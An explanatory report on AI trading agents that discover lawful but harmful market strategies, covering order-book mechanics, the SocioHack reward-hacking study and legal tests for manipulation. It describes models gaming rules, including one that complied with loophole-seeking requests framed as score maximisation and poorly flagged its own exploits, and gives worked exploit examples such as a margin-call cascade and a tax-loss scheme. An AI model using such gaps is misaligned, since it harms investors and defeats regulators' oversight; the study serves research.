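# AI discovery of lawful but harmful trading strategies and the risk of rapid market disruption

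## Markets, trading algorithms and the risk in outline

A trading agent is an AI system that chooses and places trades itself. If its goal is profit, it may find a strategy that breaks no rule as written, or that nobody can show to break one, but that still defeats a rule's purpose or damages the market. This report calls such a strategy a lawful exploit. An agent that uses one at machine speed may do the damage before any regulator understands the strategy.

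Concern about this risk draws on two older areas of research. Financial economists have studied for decades how automated trading behaves under stress, and AI researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Nobody has traced a flash crash (a very large price move within minutes that mostly reverses soon afterwards) to an AI that discovered a lawful exploit. The case for concern therefore rests on combining several separate claims, some better supported than others.

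### How a trade moves a price

Most share and futures exchanges run on an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell an asset at each price. Take an invented share with this book:

| Price | Shares waiting to buy | Shares waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| £10.05 | | 800 |
| £10.03 | | 500 |
| £10.02 | | 300 |
| £10.00 | 200 | |
| £9.98 | 300 | |
| £9.95 | 500 | |
| £9.80 | 1,000 | |
| £9.50 | 2,000 | |

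A buyer in a hurry pays £10.02, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. A seller in a hurry gets £10.00, the highest bid. Selling 100 shares leaves that bid in place, but selling 1,000 at once uses up the bids for 200 shares at £10.00, 300 at £9.98 and 500 at £9.95, and brings in £9,969. The best remaining bid is £9.80, so the order has lowered the price available to the next seller by 2%. This change is the order's price impact. The share has little liquidity, which is the amount people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

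Many of the waiting orders in a real order book come from market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who buys at £10.00 and sells at £10.02 makes two pence a share, but between the two trades it owns shares whose price may fall. When prices swing sharply, two pence doesn't cover that risk, so market makers widen the gap between their prices or withdraw their orders, and liquidity tends to shrink just when sellers need it.

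Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose an investor holds 1,000 of these shares, worth £10,000 at the best bid, and bought them with £1,000 of savings and a £9,000 loan. The lender requires the investor's own stake to stay at a tenth of the holding's value. (Real lenders usually let the stake shrink somewhat before demanding more, but this keeps the sums short.) If the best bid drops to £9.80, the holding is worth £9,800 and the debt is still £9,000, so the stake is £800 when it should be £980. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand to restore the stake. The investor can either pay in £180 or sell £1,800 of shares, about 184 of them, so that £800 is a tenth of what remains. A 2% fall therefore forces an investor without £180 in spare cash to sell 18% of the holding, whatever they think the share is worth.

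If a dozen investors are in the same position and none has spare cash, they must sell about 2,200 shares into a book with 1,000 bids at £9.80. The price falls to £9.50, which triggers another round of margin calls. How far this spiral can go depends on how much borrowed money is in the market. In July 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, noted that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

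### Four kinds of trading program

Computers place a large share of orders in the major markets, and most of the programs behind those orders could not discover anything.

A fixed execution algorithm carries out a decision a person has already made. For example, if a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, the program splits the purchase into small orders across the day to limit price impact. High-frequency strategies trade in thousandths or millionths of a second, often as market makers or by exploiting brief price differences between exchanges. These strategies can do harm quickly, but in the classic case they follow rules that people wrote.

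With learned prediction models, by contrast, nobody writes the rule. The model learns from past data to forecast, for example, the chance that a price will rise in the next minute, and a person or a fixed program decides what to do with the forecast. The model is trained to forecast accurately, and for that task the effect of its owner's trades on the price is mostly noise.

A trading agent can use that effect. Developers can build an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a score and shifts towards actions that scored well. If the score is profit and some pattern of orders moves the price in a profitable direction, training strengthens that pattern, whether or not anybody had thought of it. Developers can also build an agent from a large language model by giving it a goal, market data and a connection to an exchange. In practice the four kinds overlap, since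 a firm may add a learned forecast to a high-frequency engine. The risk depends on whether the program can choose its own actions and is scored on the money they make.

### What counts as a lawful exploit

Suppose an agent borrows 1,000 of the invented shares and sells them for £9,969, which lowers the best bid to £9.80. The fall triggers margin calls, and the agent places a bid for 1,000 shares at £9.60. To meet the calls, the dozen indebted investors sell their 2,200 shares, first to the bids at £9.80, then to the agent, then to the bids at £9.50. The agent returns the shares it borrowed and keeps £369, less fees.

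Every order in that sequence was genuine, in the sense that it was there to trade and did trade. A prosecutor might still call the sequence manipulation, but would probably need evidence that the point of the first sale was to set off the others, and with a learned strategy the evidence may amount to a large file of numerical weights. (The legal tests differ by country and get their own section.)

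The strategy can also fail. If other traders think the share is worth £10 and rush to buy at £9.80, no cascade follows, and the agent must buy back its 1,000 shares from the sellers at the top of the book for £10,031, a loss of £62. With these numbers, the strategy is profitable on average if the cascade happens more than about one time in seven. An agent could learn this in training from scores alone, without any representation of a margin call.

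Lawful but harmful trading strategies are easy to confuse with market manipulation, which the law forbids because it creates an artificial price or a false impression of supply and demand. A standard form of manipulation is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade. In 2015 a federal jury in Chicago convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. Coscia used a fast program, but a rule covered his conduct and the prosecution could prove intent.

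A lawful exploit differs from a software error, in which the program fails at its task. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital put faulty code into its trading system and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The owner of a program that is using a lawful exploit may be slow to switch it off, partly because the program is doing its task well.

Other strategies are ordinary hard competition. Trading firms have built chains of microwave towers to send prices between Chicago and New Jersey a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. Slower traders lose money to them, but prices in the two places also line up faster. Some economists consider the race wasteful, so the line between hard competition and harmful trading isn't sharp. The working test is whether a strategy harms the market's ability to produce sensible prices and let people trade at them, or harms only competitors.

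People found lawful exploits long before AI did. American mutual funds set one price a day, at four in the afternoon in New York, and around 2000 a fund full of Japanese shares might base it on Tokyo closing prices that were some 14 hours old. Traders bought such funds after good news and sold a day or so later. They gained at the expense of long-term holders, whose losses built up slowly rather than in a crash. This "market timing" was not illegal in itself. When regulators brought cases from 2003 onwards, many were against fund managers who had promised investors to prevent the practice but let favoured clients continue.

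### The argument as a chain

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave an early general statement of the idea. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) extends the word "hacking" from computers to social systems. In a post introducing the essay at Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier starts with the tax code, which is a set of rules with inputs and outputs, much like a program. Its flaws are called loopholes, and the accountants and tax attorneys who look for them are its hackers. Schneier sees no reason why someone couldn't train an AI on the world's tax laws and court rulings, or on the rules of financial markets, and asks what new hacks it would find. In a companion article, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) predicts that AI will exploit such flaws with unprecedented speed, scale and scope.

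That is an argument from analogy, and in 2021 it was a forecast. It makes the search for gaps plausible. It doesn't establish that the gaps in market rules are profitable, or that using them would bring a market down. For a trading strategy to cause rapid disruption in the way that people fear, five things have to be true of it:

1. A system optimising for profit finds a gap between what the rules forbid and what they are for.
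2. The strategy that uses the gap is lawful, or nobody can prove otherwise.
3. The strategy pays, after costs and after other traders have reacted.
4. It destabilises the market, and does more than move money from one trader to another.
5. The harm spreads faster than firms, exchanges and regulators can recognise and stop it.

Each link in this chain needs its own evidence, so the sections below test them separately. A chain of plausible claims can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would hold together about a third of the time. Some of the links also make others less likely. A strategy that visibly wrecks a market invites an investigation that may find it unlawful, and a crash can ruin the trader who set it off. However, the chance that some strategy disrupts the market is higher than the chance that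 any particular one does, because many agents may search for years and only one needs to succeed.

Financial authorities have taken parts of the argument seriously for some time. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied it to trading in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), Hall warned that telling an algorithm to maximise profit without constraints could lead to collusion or destabilising behaviour, and that neural networks could learn the value of amplifying an outside shock. That is close to the margin-call example above. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that point from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify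 volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Not all such warnings support the five-link chain. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, names AI's growing ability to carry out cyber attacks as the most immediate concern for financial stability. Her main worry about trading is agents that respond alike to the same trigger and so amplify volatility in a crisis. Such herding, in which many traders take the same side at the same time, needs no gap in the rules and no discovery. Breeden adds that the danger grows if agents' objectives drift from the original goals or from those of public policy, which is closer to the lawful exploit.

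### How much autonomy AI has in finance now

Little of this can happen in regulated markets until firms let AI trade, and so far few do. The best current figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which asked about agents in detail. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for some actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

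Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and the figure covers all agents, not only those that trade. DIGIT also reports a figure more relevant to markets, which is that at most 9% of firms have agents placing trades or plan to within a year. The same upper limit applies to other sensitive tasks, such as starting payments. The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves. The survey also does not cover traders whom no UK regulator supervises, including those in decentralised finance, where public programs on a blockchain run the trading and no intermediary can refuse a transaction.

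The figures also do not mean that people make nearly all the trades. Execution algorithms and high-frequency programs were routine long before people talked about agents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. This does not mean that people make nearly all of these firms' trades either. The firms automate a great deal but, on this account, do not leave the final choice of what to buy and sell to AI.

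The Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee judges that agentic AI is still used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give it more authority. It also warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond, even if each system worked as intended. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while.

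Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She cited estimates that the length of software task the latest models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. Firms are choosing this restraint, and competition could weaken it. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers already provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood such outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A firm that relies on those assurances could adopt a trading agent without knowing much about what its training had rewarded.

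Regulators are adopting AI more slowly than the firms they supervise. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) presents a worldwide survey in which 40% of industry respondents described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of regulators.

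## How optimisation finds gaps in rules

An agent that maximises profit has no reason to stay well within the rules. If a rule reduces its profit, its most profitable strategy is usually at the limit of what the rule allows, where small mistakes in the wording matter most.

### Permitted actions and harmless actions

Regulators would like to permit every harmless market action and prohibit every harmful one. But nobody can list in advance which sequences of orders would hurt a market, so regulators write rules about things they can observe or argue over in court, such as an order's size, its timing or the trader's intent. The rules therefore prohibit some harmless actions and permit some harmful ones, which are lawful exploits. An agent that learns from profit alone also treats illegal actions that nobody can prove as if they were permitted, because it is never penalised for them.

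The agent's task is to

maximise profit(*a*) over all actions *a* in P.

H doesn't appear in that line. The agent will choose a harmful action whenever the best-paying action in P is harmful, and it doesn't need a concept of harm to do so.

Suppose an exchange bars each trader from selling more than 1,000 of a company's shares in one clock minute. The order book takes about a minute to refill, and selling more than that within any 60 seconds would leave other sellers with hardly any bids. An agent forecasts from public news that the price will fall by 30p within the next minute. It can borrow shares, sell them and buy them back after the fall. It earns 30p a share, minus trading costs that grow with the square of the number sold (£50 for 1,000 shares and £200 for 2,000).

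| Action | Permitted as worded? | Harmful? | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell nothing | Yes | No | £0 |
| Sell 500 shares | Yes | No | £137.50 |
| Sell 1,000 shares | Yes | No | £250 |
| Sell 2,000 shares at 11:59:30 | No | Yes | £400 |
| Sell 1,000 shares at 11:59:59 and 1,000 at 12:00:00 | Yes | Yes | £400 |

With no rule, the agent would sell 3,000 shares and make £450. Profit is still rising at 1,000 shares, so an agent that respected the rule's purpose would sell up to the limit and make £250. An agent bound only by the rule's wording would sell 1,000 shares at the end of one clock minute and another 1,000 at the start of the next, selling 2,000 shares in two seconds and making £400.

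The exchange can fix this by applying the limit to any 60-second period instead of each clock minute. The agent might then use a second account, or sell a derivative whose price follows the share's. Obeying the purpose of the rule still costs the agent £150, so it can gain that much by finding another way around the rule. A bigger fine doesn't help either, because it applies only to selling too much in a clock minute, which the agent never does.

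A large search can find even rare gaps. If one candidate strategy in 10,000 falls in a profitable gap, a person who tries 100 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a program that tries 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. Reinforcement learning should need fewer attempts, because it favours actions that have already made money.

Optimisation does not always lead to harm, because the most profitable action is sometimes harmless. Regulators can also draw P well inside H, so that even actions near the edge of P are safe, but this forbids a good deal of useful trading. How often the most profitable permitted action is harmful is an empirical question.

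### The SocioHack experiment

The most direct test so far is *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that a regulation looks a lot like a reward function in reinforcement learning. Both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both leave their purpose partly unstated. A model that learns to hack rewards in training might therefore learn to exploit laws in the same way.

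To find out, the researchers built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, in areas such as finance, tax, patents and air travel, as they stood before a known loophole was closed. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 are copies of the systems with planted loopholes, moved to invented worlds such as a magical academy so that a model can't rely on its training data about real institutions.

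The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each system it sees the text of the regulation, its own role and task, the scoring rubric and the list of patches so far. It doesn't see the list of actions that the simulation recognises, or the rules for how each action changes the outcome. Hiding these stops the model from simply trying combinations of actions until one scores well. Each round of training then goes as follows:

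1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, translates each plan into actions from the hidden list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. A plan that breaks a patch, or makes no sense, gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Training shifts the model towards the plans that did better than the average of their group.
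5. Gemini-3-flash writes a patch against each successful exploit, and the patch goes into the prompt for the next round.

A plan that sets a new record can therefore score 2, a valid plan that doesn't can score at most 1.5, and an exploit that a patch already covers scores 0. After ten rounds the model has written 60 plans. The prompt includes an instruction to get a high score but none to look for loopholes, although the growing list of patches gives clues about where earlier exploits were.

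Liu and colleagues then compared the model's strategies with the amendments that real institutions had later made. They measured recall, the share of those amendments that at least one strategy matched, and precision, the share of strategies that matched an amendment. For comparison, they tested three other methods that were allowed the same number of plans but did not let the model learn.

| Method, on the 32 real regulations | Recall | Precision |
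|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Sampling all the plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search, combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

One of the systems covers airline tickets. A flight with a stop can cost less than a direct flight to the place where it stops, so some travellers buy the longer journey and get off at the stop. Airlines have repeatedly amended their rules to prevent this. Starting from the rules without those amendments, the trained model proposed looking for such tickets, carrying only hand luggage (checked bags go on to the final destination) and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. That single plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

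The airline plan also shows a weakness in the headline figure. On average, the first successful strategy in each system already matched 44% of the amendments. The plans evidently combine many tricks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge may give a broad plan too much credit.

The gain from learning is smaller than the 61% suggests, at 7.5 percentage points over the untrained model writing its plans in one go. The untrained model could already find most of the loopholes, perhaps because it had read about them, since all 32 regulations have publicly documented ones. Reinforcement learning still found 52% of the loopholes planted in the invented worlds, so memory can't be the whole explanation, but plain sampling found 61%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each invented system having a single planted weakness, which leaves little more for a persistent search to find.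 They also report that a model trained only on the real regulations could find more of the planted loopholes than models trained on the invented systems, by more than 15 points at its best checkpoint, which is some evidence that the training taught a general skill.

About 13% of the distinct strategies found in the real regulations matched no amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes and others may not work, but the experiment can't fully separate the two.

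The effect also appeared in four other open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family, which reached recall between 46% and 52% after the same training. The smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 9 billion. These runs don't separate what training added from what each model could already do.

### Attempts to stop the search

Liu and colleagues also tried several ways of preventing the behaviour, with little success. They multiplied the penalties in the scoring rubrics by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but changed overall recall little, and the model still recovered most of the historical loopholes at 20 times the normal penalty. This fits the share-selling example, because a penalty changes the ranking only of plans that incur it.

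Changes to the training method did little more. Average recall on three of the regulations was 0.70 with no defence. The best setting, which made the model's plans less varied, lowered it to 0.57, while others left it about the same or raised it slightly. Results for a single regulation fluctuated enough that small differences between settings are probably noise.

Whether the model refused depended on how the request was worded. When the researchers asked it outright to hack a system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high score under the same rules, it almost never refused, although it produced the same kind of plan. They also had the model review its own strategies, and it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It was better at spotting loopholes that used openly legal or ethical language than those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on two rules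 interacting.

The patches are the most interesting defence because they resemble what regulators do. In five systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. In the one based on pharmaceutical patents, the model found 64 loopholes and the simulation added 58 constraints. Later plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed its form to satisfy the new wording. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and discovery continue in a cycle without reaching a stable point. Their figures suggest that patching works slightly better than that, since scores peaked in the first half of almost every run and no plan passed in the last round in four of the five systems. Enough patches may well stop an exploit, but they may also leave little that anyone is allowed to do.

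These tests cover defences inside the model and patches written by a model. They leave out human reviewers, formal checks of the rules and monitoring after release.

One limit of the simulation is that a single language model acts as both the institution and the judge. Human annotators accepted its reading of the plans about 90% of the time, and it agreed with human verdicts on 93 of 100 matches between strategies and amendments. The researchers also checked whether the model being tested had merely learned what the simulator scores highly. When asked which of two plans would score higher, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. These checks cover only how the simulator read the plans, and a plan that works in the simulation may still fail in a real institution. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage.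 They tested no closed frontier models and no agents that act through tools. Since all five models were small or mid-sized, the results may well understate what the strongest systems could find.

The experiment supports the first step in the argument about trading, that a system optimising for a score finds gaps between a rule and its purpose. It has no order book or rival traders, so it doesn't test whether exploiting such gaps would be profitable or would destabilise a market.

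### A financial example: Rule 10b5-1

One of the 32 real regulations concerns insider trading. US law forbids company insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. But executives who receive much of their pay in shares need some way to sell them, and they often have such information. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 10b5-1 to address this. An executive with no inside information could write a plan that fixed the amounts, prices and dates of future trades. If the executive later learned inside information, the trades could still go ahead, and the plan would be a defence against a charge of insider trading.

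The rule's text left room for two manoeuvres. First, it set no waiting period, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell under it the same day. The defence never covered plans adopted while holding inside information, but as the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) acknowledges, an outsider can hardly tell whether an executive had any. Second, the rule let executives cancel their plans. Cancelling a planned sale falls outside insider trading law, which covers only purchases and sales.

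The right to cancel a planned share sale is worth money. Suppose an executive plans to sell 10,000 shares at $50 just before the company's results, which are equally likely to move the price to $45 or to $55. Someone who always sells gets $50 a share. An executive who sees the results early can let the sale go ahead if they are bad, and get $50, or cancel it if they are good, and keep a share worth $55. The average is $52.50 a share, a gain of $25,000 on the plan. *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (Lenkey, 2019) derives the insider's best plan in a mathematical model and finds that it balances the benefit of spreading one's wealth against exploiting the right to cancel. Finding this strategy doesn't require machine learning, and any good enough optimiser, human or not, should find it.

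Real executives seem to have found it. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, Jagolinzer (2009) found that sales under these plans tended to come after good performance by the firm and before bad, and did better than sales by colleagues without plans. The SEC also cites Jagolinzer's evidence that insiders cancelled their sales plans shortly before the price rose. But later work by Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found trades under the old plans generally less opportunistic than insiders' other trades.

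The SEC amended the rule in December 2022, 13 years after Jagolinzer's article. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it, and longer if the company has not yet reported results for that quarter, up to a maximum of 120 days. The amendment also restricts overlapping plans and plans for a single trade, and requires insiders to act in good faith throughout a plan, not only when they adopt it.

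Two studies from October 2025 disagree about how well the 2022 reform worked. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, and that insiders became less likely to sell under a plan just before bad news. But prices still rose after insiders cancelled plans, and insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting plans kept trading opportunistically outside them. *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of their plans. It also found that the reform closed the loopholes, but that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. One plausible explanation it gives is that opportunistic trading moved to just within the new limits.

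That would be another case like the £150 prize. The SEC closed particular routes to profit, but executives still know more than other investors, and the profit comes from that knowledge.

SocioHack's version of Rule 10b5-1 started from the text before the amendment. In the standard training run, the model recovered 40% of the later fixes, compared with 80% for a set of international tax rules and 90% for a bankruptcy rule. The harm under the original Rule 10b5-1 was slow, with executives gaining at the expense of other investors over two decades without causing a crash.

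### Finding flaws in law without a score

Two earlier studies asked language models to find legal flaws by reading, with no simulated payoff to learn from, and the models did much worse.

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) takes its title from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. A legal zero-day is a new discovery about how laws work, made outside the legal system. It must take effect at once without a court case, cause serious disruption and take weeks or months to repair. The paper's model case is Australia in 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but few politicians had checked how other countries' citizenship laws applied to them. The discovery that some were dual citizens forced the deputy prime minister to resign, threatened the government's majority and disrupted its work for about 18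 months.

To measure whether AI could find such flaws, volunteer lawyers took real statutes and made small, plausible changes that broke something important. In one puzzle, narrowing a few definitions put a range of harmful conduct outside the law. Each puzzle took a lawyer between 3 and 10 hours to write. Six models then read the original and altered texts as reviewers checking a bill before it took effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the six, compared the answers with the lawyer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 10.00%, followed by o3 with 6.67%, and the lowest score was 1.85%. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 points either way, which is too wide to rank the models reliably, but all six clearly did badly.

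These models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are best treated as a baseline for that period. The scores also aren't comparable with SocioHack's 61%, because each legal puzzle had only one correct answer. In SocioHack, a strategy could match any of several amendments, and the model had 60 attempts with a score after each.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests more fully what models can find by reading rules alone, using 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies. For each one, two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, were given the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5's.

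One of the 11 strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pooled investment that passes its gains and losses to its members for tax purposes. In an invented example, a taxpayer owns 90% of such a fund. The fund buys two opposite bets, so when one loses $100, the other gains $100. It closes the losing bet first, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other members then put in enough money to shrink the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The fund has made nothing overall, yet the taxpayer has an $80 loss to set against other income. Congress has restricted pairs of opposite bets, but the strategy avoids those limits by closing both within one year. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and tax authority documents and found no earlier example.

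The models were much worse at telling good strategies from bad ones. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. The correct answer was always no, but OpenAI's o3 answered yes for 12 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 for 14 and Claude 4 for 20. When models graded whole strategies, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

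That left human experts as the only reliable source of feedback. Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and each strategy in the collection took at least nine hours to write up and check, so training a model on thousands of attempts would be too expensive. One way around this is to translate the law into code. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe work by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), who let virtual agents explore such a translation and used the money each sequence of actions made as a sign of a possible loophole. The translation is also expensive, and it is unclear whether the approach could cover more than a few sections of tax law.

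Schneier predicted in 2021 that AI would find flaws of this kind, and now thinks this has begun. In *AI Doesn’t Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) recalls describing AIs that hack systems on their own, without malice, as mostly science fiction, but says cases have become more common, especially in the past year.

### Why markets suit the search, and what slows it

Markets provide the feedback that tax law lacks. A trading agent learns within seconds or days how much a strategy earned, and that figure needs no legal interpretation. The agent can try many small variations, and a firm can run many copies of it at once.

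However, profit is easy to measure, so an agent gets more consistent feedback on it than on legality or harm. An exchange's computers immediately reject an order above a size limit, but a broad ban on manipulation produces no signal until an investigator takes an interest, perhaps years later. Hardly anyone measures harm to the market trade by trade. An agent trained on profit will therefore learn exactly where the mechanical limits are and very little about the broad standards, unless its developers add another signal. That makes exploits more likely where the law depends on intent or purpose.

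The profit signal is also noisy. Suppose a strategy earns 0.05% a day on average, and its daily results typically vary by 1% either way. To be reasonably sure that the profit isn't luck, one would need enough data for the average to be about twice its standard error. That takes (2 × 1 ÷ 0.05)², or 1,600 trading days, which is more than six years. By then the market, and probably the rules, will have changed. A strategy with the same ratio of profit to noise on each trade, but a thousand independent trades a day, would provide the same evidence in under two days. Learning by trial is therefore far more practical for fast trading than for slow trading, which is a concern for market stability.

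A large search also produces false discoveries. If a worthless strategy has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a test on past data, a program that tries 1,000 of them will find about 25 that pass. Many of an agent's apparent discoveries will be chance patterns in past data that lose money as soon as the agent trades on them.

Failed experiments in a real market lose money, whereas SocioHack's model could fail dozens of times for the price of some computing. Other traders may also notice what a trading agent is doing and adapt. Developers avoid these problems by training agents on records of past prices, but those records don't include any reaction to the agent's own orders. An agent trained on them can learn to predict prices, but not what would have happened if it had sold 2,000 shares at midday. To find an exploit that works by moving the price, it needs either a simulated market with other traders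 who respond, or a real market and an owner who can afford the losses. In a simulated market, it may learn the flaws of the simulation.

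## Where the law separates lawful trading from manipulation

Most manipulation laws depend on why a trader made a trade, which an exchange's computers can't check. The same sale can be lawful for a pension fund and criminal for someone who only wanted the price to fall. If an AI agent learned to make the sale through training that rewarded only profit, a court may not recognise any reason behind it.

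### The statutory tests

In the US, the law that applies depends on the instrument traded. The SEC enforces the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and most swaps. These are contracts whose value follows some other price or rate. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges for wilful violations of either act. In the EU, the main civil rule is Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit.

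| Rule | What the trader must do | State of mind | Is an effect enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Make a series of trades that moves the price or creates active trading | Purpose of getting others to buy or sell | No |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Use a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with a trade | Intent, though most courts accept recklessness | No |
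| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Cause an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it | No |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1) (fraud-based manipulation) | Use a manipulative or deceptive device | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Place a bid or offer | Intent to cancel it before it trades | No |
| EU and UK, Article 12(1)(a) | Trade, or place an order, in a way that is likely to mislead or to fix an artificial price | None | Yes, subject to a defence |

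Price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act is the hardest of these to prove. The CFTC must show that the trader was able to influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that the trader caused it and that the trader specifically intended to cause it. Courts usually define an artificial price as one that doesn't reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. To prove attempted manipulation, the CFTC needs to show only the intent and some step towards carrying it out.

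Congress added the fraud-based provision in 2010 partly to avoid these difficulties. The provision does not require proof of an artificial price, and the CFTC's rule under it extends to recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have known about it. But the CFTC must still show that the trader used a manipulative or deceptive device, and some courts have read that as requiring deception.

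A trader violates the spoofing ban by placing an order with the intent to cancel it, even if the order doesn't affect the price. Under the CFTC's guidance, recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors used the ban against Coscia and Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. The ban covers futures but not shares, so the SEC brings spoofing cases under its general provisions.

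Under Article 12, by contrast, a regulator can prove a breach without proving intent, by showing that an order gave, or was likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The trader's only defence is to show both that there was a legitimate reason for the order and that it followed a market practice the regulator has formally accepted. The article also lists algorithmic strategies as a possible form of manipulation, including those that mislead by starting or worsening a trend. Criminal cases require more, because the EU directive on criminal penalties covers intentional conduct and the UK offence of creating a misleading impression also depends on the defendant's state of mind.

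The agent sells borrowed shares to set off margin calls, then buys more cheaply from the investors who have to sell. If a person had planned this, section 9(a)(2) would fit quite well, because the first sale is meant to make other people sell. Article 12 doesn't require intent, but the regulator would have to argue that a genuine sale gave a misleading signal or that £9.80 was an artificial price, and the meaning of "artificial" would still be unsettled.

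### Open-market manipulation

Some manipulation involves an obvious falsehood. In a wash trade, for example, the same person is both buyer and seller, so the reported trade shows demand that doesn't exist. Open-market manipulation consists of real trades with other people, made openly and at the trader's own risk, and only the trader's purpose can make them unlawful.

Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, made trades of this kind in 2017. His fund held an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand by early January. On 26 December, when few people were trading, he sold dollars for rand, about $725 million in all, until the rate crossed that level. He had told a bank employee in messages that this was his aim. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud in 2023, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the conviction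 in September 2025.

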